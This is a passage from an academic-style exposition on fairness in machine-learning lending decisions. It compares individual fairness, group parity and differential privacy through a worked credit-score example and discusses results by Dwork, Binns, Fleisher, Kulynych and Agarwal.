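The lender can't make both assumptions, because half of group A scores 0.8 and only a fifth of group B does. If the scores are accurate, low scorers in the two groups are at distance 0. Suppose instead that the groups are equal and that the records understate some people in group B. Half of the group, or 100 people, would then have a true repayment chance of 0.8. The records identify 40 of them. The other 60 are somewhere among the 160 low scorers, so each low scorer in group B has a 37.5% chance of being one of them. The lender's best estimate of that person's chance of repaying is

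0.375 × 0.8 + 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.55.

Low scorers in group A stay at 0.4, which puts them 0.15 away from low scorers in group B.

Friedler and colleagues conclude that some notions of fairness are fundamentally incompatible, while Binns uses much the same ideas to argue that individual and group measures are not fundamentally incompatible. They disagree partly because they mean different things by individual fairness. The method that Friedler and colleagues analyse preserves distances in the data, errors included, whereas Binns allows the decision-maker to correct the data first.

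### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues propose a method for groups that differ too much for the Lipschitz condition to produce parity. Their "fair affirmative action" requires parity, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxes it between groups. They note that this makes particular sense when distances between members of different groups are less reliable than distances within a group.

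Let S be the disadvantaged group and T the other group. The method has four steps:

1. Give each member of S a set of probabilities for being matched with each member of T. The matches must cover T evenly, and the average distance between partners should be as small as possible.
2. Adjust the decision-maker's loss function so that a decision about a member of T also counts its effect on that person's partners in S.
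3. Find the rule for T that minimises this loss, subject to the Lipschitz condition.
4. For each member of S, draw a partner at random and apply the partner's chances.

In the lending example, S is group B and T is group A. Group B's high scorers get high-scoring partners from group A. Its low scorers are paired with the rest of group A, so each has a 37.5% chance of a high-scoring partner and a 62.5% chance of a low-scoring one. As before, the best rule for group A approves all high scorers and 60% of low scorers, and the adjustment in step 2 doesn't change it. A low scorer in group B therefore has an approval chance of 0.375 × 100% + 0.625 × 60% = 75%.

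Both groups now have an approval rate of 80%, and accuracy is 61.6%. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

| Rule | Approved in A (high, low) | Approved in B (high, low) | Accuracy | Parity gap | Largest gap at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for both groups | 100%, 60% | 100%, 60% | 62.1% | 12 points | 0 |
| Fair affirmative action | 100%, 60% | 100%, 75% | 61.6% | 0 | 15 points |
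| Parity with no Lipschitz condition | 100%, 0% | 100%, 37.5% | 67.6% | 0 | 37.5 points |
| Approve everyone | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 57.6% | 0 | 0 |

Parity reduces accuracy much less when the lender can treat the groups separately. Moving from the best common rule to exact parity then lowers accuracy by half a point, whereas accuracy drops to 57.6% if the lender has to use one rule for everyone. Equal opportunity still fails slightly, because 86.7% of expected repayers in group A get loans, compared with 83.3% in group B.

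Parity follows from the matching. Group B's partners cover group A evenly, so the average chance of approval is the same in both groups.

Dwork and colleagues also limit how far the rule breaks the Lipschitz condition between groups. For any person in S, their partner in T and any other member of T belong to the same group, so the treatment of those two differs by no more than the distance between them. That distance is at most the distance from the person in S to the other member of T, plus the distance from the person in S to their partner. The violation is therefore no larger than the distance between partners, and the average violation across S is no larger than the average distance between partners.

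In the example, partners are 0.12 apart on average, which is the earthmover distance between the groups. The average violation also equals 0.12, because 80% of group B are low scorers and each gets a 15-point advantage. But every low scorer in group A faces a 15-point gap where the Lipschitz condition allows none.

The example omits the full method's requirement that any two members of S have matching probabilities that differ by no more than the distance between them. This requirement guarantees that any rule satisfying the Lipschitz condition in T also satisfies it within S. With it, the lender would approve 92.8% of group B's high scorers and 76.8% of its low scorers, and accuracy would be 61.4%. The simpler matching also satisfies the Lipschitz condition within group B here, since its approval chances of 100% and 75% differ by less than the permitted 40 points.

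A lender could skip the matching and drop the Lipschitz condition between groups but still require parity. An honest lender would choose the same 60% and 75%, because they give the highest accuracy under those constraints. But a hostile lender could approve 48% of group B's high scorers and 88% of its low scorers, and the group's approval rate would still be 80%. Matching guards against this self-fulfilling prophecy by linking people in group B to similar people in group A.

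### Adjusting the metric instead

Dwork and colleagues also consider changing the metric so that the Lipschitz condition itself leads to parity. They connect this with a common argument for affirmative action, that existing measures miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop. The strongest members of a disadvantaged group should then count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. Some college admissions offices do this by adding points to test scores. In an example from Binns, a 1500 on the SAT, a US college entrance test, from someone in the disadvantaged group counts the same as a 1600 from someone in the more advantaged group.

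The lender can do the same by giving group B's low scorers the adjusted score of 0.55. People with scores of 0.8, 0.55 and 0.4 then have approval chances of 100%, 75% and 60%. The difference in approval chance between any two applicants equals the distance between their scores, so the fair affirmative action rule now satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair. A lender that believed the adjusted scores would choose this rule even without a parity requirement, because it is the most accurate Lipschitz rule for those scores.

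The lending example's strongest support for Binns's view is that the same decisions violate individual fairness by 15 points under one metric and satisfy it completely under another.

Adjusting the metric has two disadvantages compared with fair affirmative action. It hides the size of the preference, because the 15 points no longer count as a departure. It also doesn't guarantee parity for other decision-makers. Under the adjusted scores, the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.15, so a lender with different aims could satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still produce a 15-point gap.

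Changing the distances between groups in some other way wouldn't solve this second problem. All of group B's low scorers look the same to the lender. Any matching must pair some of them, making up at least 30% of group B, with high scorers in group A, and others, making up at least another 30%, with low scorers in group A. Group A's high and low scorers are 0.4 apart, so a low scorer in group B can't be close to both. The average distance between partners is therefore at least 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, the same as under the original metric. To do better, the lender would need information that distinguishes group B's low scorers from one another.

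### Whether similar treatment can define fairness

If the right metric can make a rule fair, it matters a lot how people justify the metric. Fleisher (2021) argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that people must make moral judgments before they can build such a metric, and that individual fairness therefore cannot define fairness.

Fleisher compares two universities. One trains a model on past admissions decisions that favoured white applicants. The model predicts success accurately, because racism at the university and in the job market also holds black students back. The other university adds points to black applicants' test scores to make up for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Both models take race into account, and both satisfy the Lipschitz condition under some metric. To prefer the second university's model, we need a view about which uses of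 race are fair, and the idea of similarity doesn't provide one.

Someone could defend individual fairness as a way to collect moral judgments and find decisions that contradict them. Fleisher thinks this is promising, but it gives up the claim to define fairness. The problem is worse because any rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition if we define the distance between two people as the difference in how the rule treats them. So finding a metric that reconciles a rule with parity means little unless we have independent reasons to accept that metric.

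Researchers have tried to learn metrics by asking people to judge who is similar. Fleisher warns that this can build prejudice into the metric. Combining many answers cancels random mistakes but not a bias that most judges share. Fleisher recommends using group measures as a check, because they can reveal biases that show up only in aggregate.

Fleisher also gives cases in which similar treatment is not enough, such as a college that rejects every applicant. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) distinguishes comparative justice, which concerns how a person fares relative to others, from non-comparative justice, which concerns what that person is due on their own merits. The rejected applicants have only a non-comparative complaint. Fleisher argues that they could still properly call their treatment unfair, not only unjust, and that a notion of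 fairness that permits it would be less useful. This objection doesn't favour group fairness, however, because rejecting everyone also satisfies statistical parity.

Fleisher's remaining objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then raises her SAT score from 1300 to 1320, and the committee still can't choose. Fleisher infers that Bridget must be as far from the ideal applicant as Claire was with 1300, and also as far as Claire is with 1320. But the higher score brings Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can meet both conditions.

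This argument seems weaker than the others. It assumes that a committee that can't choose between two applicants must place them at equal distances from the ideal. A similarity metric doesn't have to rank people by merit, and the Lipschitz condition allows a committee to treat two applicants equally even if the distance between them isn't zero. In any case, the objection doesn't affect the lender, who cares only about the chance of repayment.

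### Whether the conflict disappears or moves into the metric

The best defence of Binns's position uses the example of a low scorer in group A who is refused a loan and complains that low scorers in group B had a better chance. If group B's scores are too low, the two applicants were not similar and the complaint fails. If the scores are accurate and the gap between the groups involves no injustice, the complaint succeeds, but the lender had no good reason to demand parity. In either case, only one of the two demands, individual fairness or group parity, is justified.

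Binns describes the two assumptions as ends of a spectrum. This defence works best at those ends, and a smaller conflict remains between them. Suppose the records hide 30 good risks in group B instead of 60, so bias explains half of the gap. Low scorers in group B then have an adjusted score of 0.475, and the most accurate Lipschitz rule approves 67.5% of them. Group B's overall approval rate is 74%, compared with 80% for group A. Closing the remaining 6-point gap would mean favouring group B's low scorers by more than the adjusted metric allows.

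People can also want parity for reasons unrelated to errors in the data. Parity would have stopped the hostile lender in the advertising example from driving away minority customers, even if every credit score had been correct. A regulator who wants that protection faces a real conflict with individual fairness.

The two ideals also give people different grounds for complaint. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that any violation of individual fairness should produce finite evidence of unfairness. A low scorer in group A can provide such evidence by naming one low scorer in group B with a better chance. No single pair of applicants can establish a parity gap. Adjusting the metric defeats the low scorer's complaint only if that person accepts the adjustment. Binns concedes that a man who loses a loan to a "less qualified" woman could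 object just as strongly to an adjusted metric as to a parity rule.

So Binns is right that the two families of measure don't have to conflict, but the disagreement is then about which metric to choose. Evidence can sometimes settle that. The original scores predict that 64 of the 160 low scorers in group B would repay and the adjusted scores predict 88, so the lender could test which scores are right by approving all 160. Evidence helps less when the injustice affects repayment itself, as it does for the single parents in Binns's bank example. Even if their records are accurate, the bank would still have to decide whether to hold those records against them.

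## The case that privacy and individual fairness are the same kind of guarantee

Dwork and colleagues observed that the Lipschitz condition can become differential privacy if its metric measures the distance between datasets instead of between people. This mathematical link usually doesn't make a private model fair to individuals, because the two guarantees protect different people.

### Datasets in place of people

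The link depends on how we compare two sets of probabilities. So far, the lender has compared chances of approval by subtraction. Differential privacy compares probabilities by division. Let D∞ be the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities that M gives to any single outcome for x and for y. The Lipschitz condition then becomes

Pr[M(x) = a] ≤ exp(d(x, y)) × Pr[M(y) = a]

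for every outcome a and every pair x and y.

Now let x and y be datasets, let M be the procedure that trains a model, and define the distance as

d(x, y) = ε × (number of records in which x and y differ).

For neighbouring datasets, the condition says that no outcome's probability may change by more than a factor of e^ε, which is pure differential privacy. For datasets that differ in k records, it allows a factor of e^(kε). Pure differential privacy implies this too, because changing the records one at a time multiplies a probability by at most e^ε at each step, so the two conditions are equivalent. Approximate differential privacy doesn't guarantee the condition, because its failure term δ allows an outcome to be possible with one dataset and impossible with its neighbour, which makes the ratio of the outcome's probabilities infinite.

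Privacy researchers have also used the condition with other metrics. *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2015) calls the general version Lipschitz privacy, and *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy* (2015) notes that it still holds after post-processing and that several private procedures can be combined. The same arithmetic applies to fairness, where the distances are between people instead of datasets. If two people at distance 0.1 each face two independent decisions that meet the condition, the probabilities of any pair of results differ by at most a factor of e^0.2.

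Comparing probabilities by division is stricter than comparing them by subtraction. The lender's best rule so far approves every high scorer and 60% of low scorers, so their chances of approval differ by the permitted 40 points. But their chances of refusal are 0% and 40%, and no multiple of zero equals 40%. A distance of 0.4 allows a ratio of only e^0.4, or 1.49, so the lender may refuse at most 1.49% of low scorers for every 1% of high scorers it refuses. By the accuracy formula, refusing 1% of high scorers loses 2.36 times as much accuracy as refusing 1% of low scorers gains, so any refusals within this limit lower accuracy overall. Under the version of individual fairness that matches differential privacy, the lender's most accurate rule is to approve everyone, unless it rescales the metric.

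### A fair rule borrowed from privacy research

Dwork and colleagues used this link to adapt the exponential mechanism, a privacy tool that Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. It chooses among options at random and makes worse options exponentially less likely. In the fairness version, the options are people. For each person x, the mechanism picks a person y with probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)) and treats x as it would treat y. The loss is the average distance between a person and the one whose treatment they receive. The mechanism takes much less computation than solving the full linear program.

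Dwork and colleagues state that the rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but the rule can violate it slightly. If the lender applies the rule to the 1,000 applicants, a high scorer has a 54.0% chance of being assigned to a high scorer, and a low scorer has a 34.5% chance. The ratio is 1.56, which exceeds the 1.49 allowed at a distance of 0.4. The standard form of the mechanism, given by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2020) in *More Than Privacy*, halves the exponent, which changes the chances to 49.0% and 39.1% and restores the guarantee.

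The main result about this rule is that its average loss stays below a constant, however many people there are, if the metric space has a low doubling dimension. A ball of radius R is everyone within distance R of a given person, and the doubling dimension is the smallest k such that 2^k balls of radius R/2 can always cover a ball of radius R. For points spread along a line it is 1, because two intervals of half the length can cover any interval. The proof also assumes a minimum distance between people. The number of people within distance r of someone then grows at most roughly like r^k, while the chance of being assigned to any one person at distance r shrinks exponentially with r, so distant assignments add little to the average loss.

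Dwork and colleagues also prove that in some spaces with a doubling dimension of order k, every rule that meets the Lipschitz condition has an average loss at least proportional to k. If a rule had a much smaller loss, most people would receive the treatment of someone very close to them. A typical person x in these spaces has about 4^k others within distance k who are all far from one another. Each of them would have a good chance of being assigned a point near their own, and the Lipschitz condition would give x at least e^(−k) times that chance of being assigned a point in the same area. These areas don't overlap and 4^k grows faster than e^k, so for large enough k, x's chances would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

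The upper bound grows exponentially with k, while the lower bound grows only linearly, and Dwork and colleagues leave this gap as an open question. The upper bound also doesn't carry over to privacy, because the space of datasets has a high doubling dimension.

A constant loss is useful only if the distances between people are much larger than the constant. The lender's applicants are never more than 0.4 apart, so even random assignment would have a loss below 0.4. If the lender uses the corrected mechanism and approves everyone assigned to a high scorer, it gets 50.9% of decisions right, well below the 57.6% it gets by approving all applicants.

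### Private training protects past borrowers

Fioretto and colleagues write that differentially private mechanisms "also ensure individual fairness", as long as the distances are those in the equivalence above. The claim is then true, but it means only that the training procedure treats similar datasets similarly, which does not imply that the trained model treats similar people similarly.

Suppose a lender uses a differentially private procedure to choose a cut-off score from records of past loans, and the procedure returns 0.6. The lender then refuses an applicant with a score of 0.599 and approves one with 0.601. Their scores differ by 0.002, but their chances of approval differ by 1. Differential privacy limits how much any one past borrower's record could affect the choice of cut-off, but not how differently that cut-off treats two new applicants. Stronger privacy wouldn't help, because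 a lender that picks 0.6 without consulting any records has ε = 0 and still refuses one applicant and approves the other.

Zhu and colleagues claim more broadly that differential privacy can help to "build fair models", but they mean something else by fairness. They describe using a private mechanism to resample the training data so that a model's results don't depend on attributes such as race or gender.

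Someone could defend the inference by pointing out that the cut-off was random and, before training, unlikely to land in the tiny gap between the two applicants. If we count the training noise as part of the decision rule, their chances of approval may have been almost equal.

Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023) reject a similar defence in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*. They argue that an employer who chooses at random among equally qualified candidates treats them alike, but one who chooses by alphabetical order does not. Standard private training uses randomness only to produce the model, which is then fixed and determines every later decision, so they compare its decisions to alphabetical order. This seems right for a lender that uses one model for months. Everyone who scores 0.599 would be rejected because of the same random draw, whereas drawing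 a new cut-off for each applicant would give each of them a separate chance.

Local privacy has the same limitation if it covers only the training data. *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (2024), for example, randomises the training records but tests the models on unaltered ones. A lender that followed this design would protect past borrowers but still see each new applicant's true details.

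### Fair models that leak

A model can also be individually fair without being private. A lender could approve every high scorer and 60% of low scorers, but approve 61% of low scorers if a particular past borrower defaulted. The two groups' chances of approval differ by 40 or 39 points, so the Lipschitz condition holds either way. But anyone who learns the approval rates and knows how the lender chose them can tell whether that borrower defaulted, so the procedure is not differentially private for any finite ε.

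Methods that make a model smooth can also cause leaks. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) distinguishes stability under changes to the training data, which fits well with differential privacy, from stability under slight changes to a finished model's input, which is closer to individual fairness. Developers often pursue input stability by training a model to give the same prediction in a small area around each training example. They can enforce this only around examples they have, so each example gains influence over the model. The paper reproduces experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled photographs, in which this training made it easier to tell whether a given picture was in the training set. It leaves open whether a better method could avoid the problem.

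Individual fairness can also expose connections between people. *Unraveling Privacy Risks of Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) considers models that learn from networks, such as a network of friends. Attackers can guess who is connected by looking for people with similar predictions, and individual fairness makes similar people's predictions more alike. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) reports experimental evidence that individual fairness made such connections less private.

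Private training may make a model less stable. The usual method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits each record's influence on every training step and adds noise. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyzes theoretically how DP-SGD harms robustness. In its model of training, the score for the correct answer tends to rise at each step, but privacy noise shrinks this rise and can reverse it.

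### Randomising the applicant's own record

The argument from privacy to fairness is much stronger if the noise goes into the applicant's own record before the lender makes a decision. Tian and Tandon (2024), in *Inference Privacy*, point out that private training does not protect someone who submits data to a finished model. To protect that person, they propose a guarantee that, for any two inputs within a set radius of each other, no output's probability differs by more than a factor of e^ε. This guarantee resembles threshold individual fairness, with probabilities compared as a ratio. Local differential privacy is the case with an infinite radius, so it covers every pair of people.

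Suppose that each applicant's record reaches the lender only through a mechanism with local privacy ε. Then any two applicants' chances of approval are within a factor of e^ε of each other, whatever model the lender uses, because the model only post-processes the randomised record. Each group's approval rate is an average of its members' chances, so the groups' rates are within the same factor. (Randomising only the protected attribute wouldn't achieve this, because the lender would still see the true score.)

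The bound also limits the difference between two people's chances. Since it applies to refusals as well as approvals, that difference can be at most

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1),

a formula that Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) use in *Individual Fairness Revisited*. At ε = 1 the limit is 0.462.

In the lending example, each applicant can use randomised response to report a score of 0.8 or 0.4, and the lender can approve everyone who reports 0.8. At ε = 1, an applicant reports the true score with a probability of e / (1 + e), or 73.1%. High scorers then have a 73.1% chance of approval and low scorers have 26.9%. Group A's approval rate is 50% and group B's is 36.1%, a gap of 13.9 points. Accuracy is

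0.424 + 0.264 × 0.731 − 0.112 × 0.269 = 0.587.

That beats approving everyone, but the 46.2-point difference between high and low scorers exceeds the 40 points that the Lipschitz condition allows. To reduce the difference to 40 points by adding more noise, the lender needs e^ε ≤ 1.4 / 0.6, so ε can be at most about 0.85. At that limit, accuracy is 57.5%, slightly worse than approving everyone.

The lender can do better by keeping ε at 1 and also approving 13.4% of the people who report a low score. This is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

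| Rule | High scorers approved | Low scorers approved | Accuracy | Parity gap | Meets the Lipschitz condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1, approve reported high scores | 73.1% | 26.9% | 58.7% | 13.9 points | No |
| ε = 1, also approve 13.4% of reported low scores | 76.7% | 36.7% | 58.5% | 12 points | Yes |
| ε = 0.85, approve reported high scores | 70% | 30% | 57.5% | 12 points | Yes |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 57.6% | 0 | Yes |

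So one rule can protect applicants' scores, treat individuals fairly and still beat the constant classifier, though by less than one percentage point. With weaker privacy, at ε = 2, the best such rule reaches 61.1% accuracy, close to the 62.1% possible with individual fairness alone. None of the rules that beat the constant classifier achieves parity. Below about ε = 0.86, the reports are so noisy that even people who report a low score are more likely than not to repay, so the lender should approve everyone.

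Local privacy is enough here partly because the example has only two scores, 0.4 apart. With finer scores, local privacy can allow large differences between very similar people. If applicants randomise only whether they are above or below 0.6, someone with a score of 0.599 has a 26.9% chance of being reported as above at ε = 1, while someone with 0.601 has a 73.1% chance. Preventing this requires noise that depends on the distance between people, so that very similar people become almost indistinguishable.

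Yeom and Fredrikson show how to do this for any model. They add random noise to a person's features before running the model, drawing noise t with probability density proportional to exp(−2 × the distance from 0 to t). Moving a person by a distance d then changes the probability of each outcome by a factor of at most e^(2d). By the formula above, that probability can change by at most (e^(2d) − 1) / (e^(2d) + 1), which is never more than d. The Lipschitz condition therefore holds even if the original model has a sharp cut-off.

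With a cut-off of 0.6, this noise gives applicants who score 0.599 and 0.601 approval chances of 49.9% and 50.1%. If scores run from 0 to 1, the decision is also locally private with ε = 2, so the same noise provides both guarantees. In the lending example, however, high scorers have a 66.5% chance of approval, low scorers have a 33.5% chance, and accuracy is only 56.2%. Moving the cut-off doesn't make this rule better than approving everyone.

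Yeom and Fredrikson had more success on four real datasets, where neural networks with Gaussian noise were often about as accurate as the originals. However, their results depend on the metric. Yeom and Fredrikson based it on the weights that simple linear models gave to each feature of the same data, so the metric could carry over any bias in those data.

### Decisions that depend on the privacy noise

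Most private training adds noise to the model and not to the applicant's record. If a lender repeated the training on the same data with new noise, some applicants would get a different answer. Kulynych and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their measure, called disagreement, is

4 × P × (1 − P),

where P is the share of training runs in which a person gets a favourable decision. It is 0 if every run gives the same answer and 1 if the decision amounts to a fair coin toss.

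Suppose private training adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to a cut-off of 0.6. An applicant who scores 0.8 gets a loan in almost every run, while one who scores 0.61 gets a loan in only 58% of runs, a disagreement of 0.97. In this simple case, the noise mostly affects people close to the cut-off. Kulynych and colleagues found that with more complicated data, it can also change the decision for people whom an ordinary model classifies confidently.

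Their main experiments used logistic regression on four small public datasets. For each value of ε between 0.5 and 2.5, they trained 5,000 models on the same records and changed only the privacy noise. Without that noise, every run would produce the same model, because this kind of training has a single best solution. The table gives average disagreement and AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (50% is no better than guessing).

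| Dataset | Disagreement at ε = 0.5 | Disagreement at ε = 2.5 | AUC at ε = 0.5 | AUC at ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card approval | 1.00 | 0.93 | 52% | 62% |
| Skin disease | 0.96 | 0.70 | 62% | 83% |
| Contraceptive choice | 0.90 | 0.37 | 58% | 68% |
| Breast tumours | 0.62 | 0.25 | 76% | 85% |

Disagreement rose with the level of privacy on every dataset. The credit result is weak evidence about useful models, even though it looks the most alarming for a lender. The credit dataset had only 489 training records with 46 features each, and the private models trained on them barely beat guessing.

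The tumour data are more informative because the models worked fairly well. At ε = 0.5, 58% of the models classified a 56-year-old patient's malignant tumour as malignant and 42% as benign. At ε = 2.5, disagreement for this patient fell to about 0.55, meaning roughly 84% of the models were correct. But even at ε = 2.5, one patient in twenty in the test data had a disagreement of 0.96 or more.

Kulynych and colleagues also used DP-SGD to train 50 neural networks at each privacy level on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2.22, accuracy averaged 65.4% and varied little between runs. Disagreement averaged 0.11 but was at least 0.81 for the worst-affected 5% of pictures. Similar overall accuracy can therefore hide large changes in individual decisions. Better accuracy may not solve this problem, because on simulated data some examples had a disagreement of 0.8 even among models within one percentage point of the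 best possible accuracy.

The effect can differ between groups. In the contraception data, average disagreement was higher for people aged 16 to 30 than for those aged 30 to 40. The gap shrank under strong privacy, but only because decisions became close to random for everyone.

Decisions about individuals can be arbitrary even without privacy noise. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found that random choices in training can change individual decisions, mostly near the decision threshold. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) found that the method of filling in missing data alone changed the share of people who could receive conflicting predictions from 14% to 24% in an income-prediction task. Privacy noise can add to this variation. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning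 (Extended Version)* (2025) trained image classifiers with 500 random seeds and often found a wider spread of accuracy with private training. In one comparison, the best and worst runs were 5.57 percentage points apart with privacy and 3.61 points apart without it.

A fixed model gives the same answer to two applicants with identical records, so this arbitrariness does not itself breach individual fairness. The objection is that the lender can't justify a refusal that different noise would have reversed. Variation between lenders may even help applicants, because someone refused by one lender can try another, whereas identical models would all refuse that person. Such variation is little help to a patient, who needs one correct diagnosis.

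Kulynych and colleagues recommend measuring disagreement before using a private model. Retraining the model 5,000 times estimates one person's disagreement to within 0.08, with 95% confidence. The number of runs needed grows only slowly with the number of people. But the test uses the private records again, so telling applicants their results could reveal information about past borrowers. Publishing the retrained models would carry a similar risk. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) shows that releasing many equally good models leaks more about the training data than releasing one. A lender would have to add noise to the disagreement figures as well, and Kulynych and colleagues leave open whether the figures would still be accurate enough to use.

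## The case that strict privacy rules out group fairness in any useful model

Differential privacy and individual fairness share the same mathematics, but the definition of privacy does not refer to groups. *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a single classifier can be both private and fair to groups. Its main negative result is that privacy sometimes rules out exactly equal false positive and false negative rates, even for a training procedure that sees the whole population rather than a sample. The best-known form of the claim is that no procedure can satisfy pure differential privacy, guarantee equal opportunity and be more accurate than a constant classifier.

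Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the proof by Cummings and colleagues. They start with a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on one population, then construct a neighbouring population on which it supposedly doesn't. They give the two groups' true positive rates there as 1/4 − τ and 1/4 + τ, where τ is a small number, but both rates are actually 1.

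Agarwal traces the error to conditional probability. Suppose repayers in group A make up 26% of a population, repayers in group B make up 24%, and a lender approves them all. The two percentages differ, but equal opportunity depends on the share of each group's repayers who get loans, which is 100% in both groups.

Agarwal doesn't think the original argument can be repaired, but proves a stronger theorem with a different argument. The original conclusion was therefore right, which may be why the gap in its proof has received little attention. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) still credits Cummings and colleagues with proving the impossibility, and Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, also cites their result without mentioning the gap.

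### Agarwal's proof

Under Agarwal's theorem, a procedure that satisfies pure differential privacy and always produces an approximately fair classifier can produce only constant classifiers, however large ε is. The theorem covers statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and any other measure that stops one group from faring much worse than another.

The proof begins with what privacy does to small probabilities. Suppose a lender's training procedure T produces a classifier h with some positive probability when it runs on a file X. If another file X′ differs from X in k records, then pure differential privacy requires

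Pr[T(X′) = h] ≥ e^(−kε) × Pr[T(X) = h].

The right-hand side is never zero. A lender with 1,000 records can turn its file into any other file of the same size by changing at most 1,000 records, so a classifier that is possible on one file is possible on every file. (If the procedure draws a cut-off score from a continuous range, each exact value has probability zero, but the same reasoning applies to a range of cut-offs, such as all those between 0.4 and 0.8.)

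More data wouldn't help, because in Agarwal's main version the procedure already has access to the entire population. Two populations are neighbours if the total variation distance between them is below a set limit. If that limit is 0.01, about 100 steps lead from any population to any other, each mixing in a little more of the second. If the procedure can output a classifier on the first population, it can therefore also output that classifier at each step and on the second.

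The lender has promised that its procedure will never produce an unfair classifier. If the procedure can produce a classifier on one population, it can produce the same classifier on any other, so every classifier it can produce must be fair on every population.

Only constant classifiers satisfy group fairness in every population. If a classifier h isn't constant, it approves someone and refuses someone else. If those two people belong to the same group, anyone from the other group must get a different decision from one of them. So h always treats some pair of people from different groups differently. Agarwal then imagines a population containing only copies of that pair.

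The lender's most accurate rule approves applicants who score 0.8 and refuses those who score 0.4. In Agarwal's two-point population, all 500 members of group A score 0.8 and would default, while all 500 members of group B score 0.4 and would repay. The rule therefore makes the wrong decision for every applicant, and the parity gap is 100 percentage points because it approves everyone in group A and no one in group B.

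Equal opportunity has no meaning in this population, because nobody in group A would repay. Agarwal fixes this by adding a few people with the opposite outcome:

| | Score | Would repay | Would default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8 | 10 | 490 | Approve |
| Group B | 0.4 | 490 | 10 | Refuse |

The true positive rate and the false positive rate are now both 100% in group A and 0% in group B. These gaps are the largest possible, so the theorem holds even if a regulator would tolerate a gap of 99 points. If h instead approves the person from group B and refuses the one from group A, the same construction works with the groups reversed.

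The proof doesn't depend on misleading scores, although in these populations a high score goes with a high risk of default. Suppose instead that the scores are accurate, and that all 500 members of group A score 0.8 while all 500 members of group B score 0.4. The rule still approves all of group A's repayers and none of group B's. The rule fails because the scores separate the groups completely.

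### Which assumptions matter

The argument requires pure differential privacy. Under approximate differential privacy, a classifier that training produces with probability δ or less on one file can have probability zero on a neighbouring file, so the chain of neighbours no longer guarantees that a classifier possible on one file is possible on every other.

A lender could exploit this by choosing between two rules, "approve the high scorers" and "approve everyone." The lender counts how many records would have to change before the first rule exceeded the permitted gap, and makes that rule more likely as the count rises. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the privacy bound allows the probability to rise from exactly zero to exactly one over 28 records. If at least 28 records would have to change, the lender would always get the first rule, which is the useful one. No file could lead to a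 rule that is unfair on that file. Agarwal makes the same distinction to explain why existing algorithms that combine approximate privacy with equalized odds do not contradict the theorem.

Approximate privacy doesn't remove every obstacle. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) considers populations with many small subpopulations, some of which appear only once in the training data. It proves that, for some of these populations, if a private procedure makes no mistakes on any subpopulation appearing more than once, it must do worse than random guessing on minority subpopulations. This result holds for ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01. The majority is mostly unaffected because nearly all of its subpopulations appear several times. Unlike Agarwal's theorem, this result depends on a shortage of data about particular people.

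Agarwal's proof also relies heavily on the requirement that fairness be certain. At ε = 1, if a procedure is certain to produce a classifier from one file, it must have a probability of at least e^(−1000), or about 1 in 10^434, of producing the same classifier from a file that differs in 1,000 records. No regulator would care about a risk that small, but certain fairness does not allow it. Agarwal suggests that a procedure could reasonably count as fair if it produces fair classifiers with high probability.

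Allowing rare failures is not enough if the regulator still wants exact equality. In a file where half of each group scores 0.8, approving only the high scorers gives exact parity. If one high scorer in group B becomes a low scorer, the share of high scorers in that group falls from 50% to 49.5%, and the only firm yes-or-no rules based on score and group that still give exact parity are the constant ones. A lender that may break parity at most 1% of the time can therefore use a non-constant rule on the changed file at most 1% of the time. By the privacy bound at ε = 1, it can use one on the original file at most 2.7% of the time, even though approving only the high scorers gives exact parity there.

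*Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (2026) proves a similar result about choosing a site for a public facility on a line. Suppose an odd number of people live at the two ends, and one person's move would shift the majority from one end to the other. By the paper's measure, a site is badly unfair if it lies in the minority's half of the line. Privacy makes the choice of site almost equally likely under the two arrangements, so on one of them the procedure must choose badly with a probability of at least

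1 / (1 + e^ε).

That is 27% at ε = 1 and 47% at ε = 0.1, so this kind of failure is far from negligible. But it occurs only where a single record changes which answers count as fair.

A regulator who tolerates a small fairness gap as well as a small chance of failure leaves more room for a useful private model. At ε = 1, the probability of choosing a given rule can fall from one half to less than one in a million when 14 records change. A lender can therefore choose a rule often on its own file and almost never on files where that rule would be unfair, provided those files differ from its own in enough records. Cummings and colleagues also prove that private learning with approximate fairness is possible on these terms.

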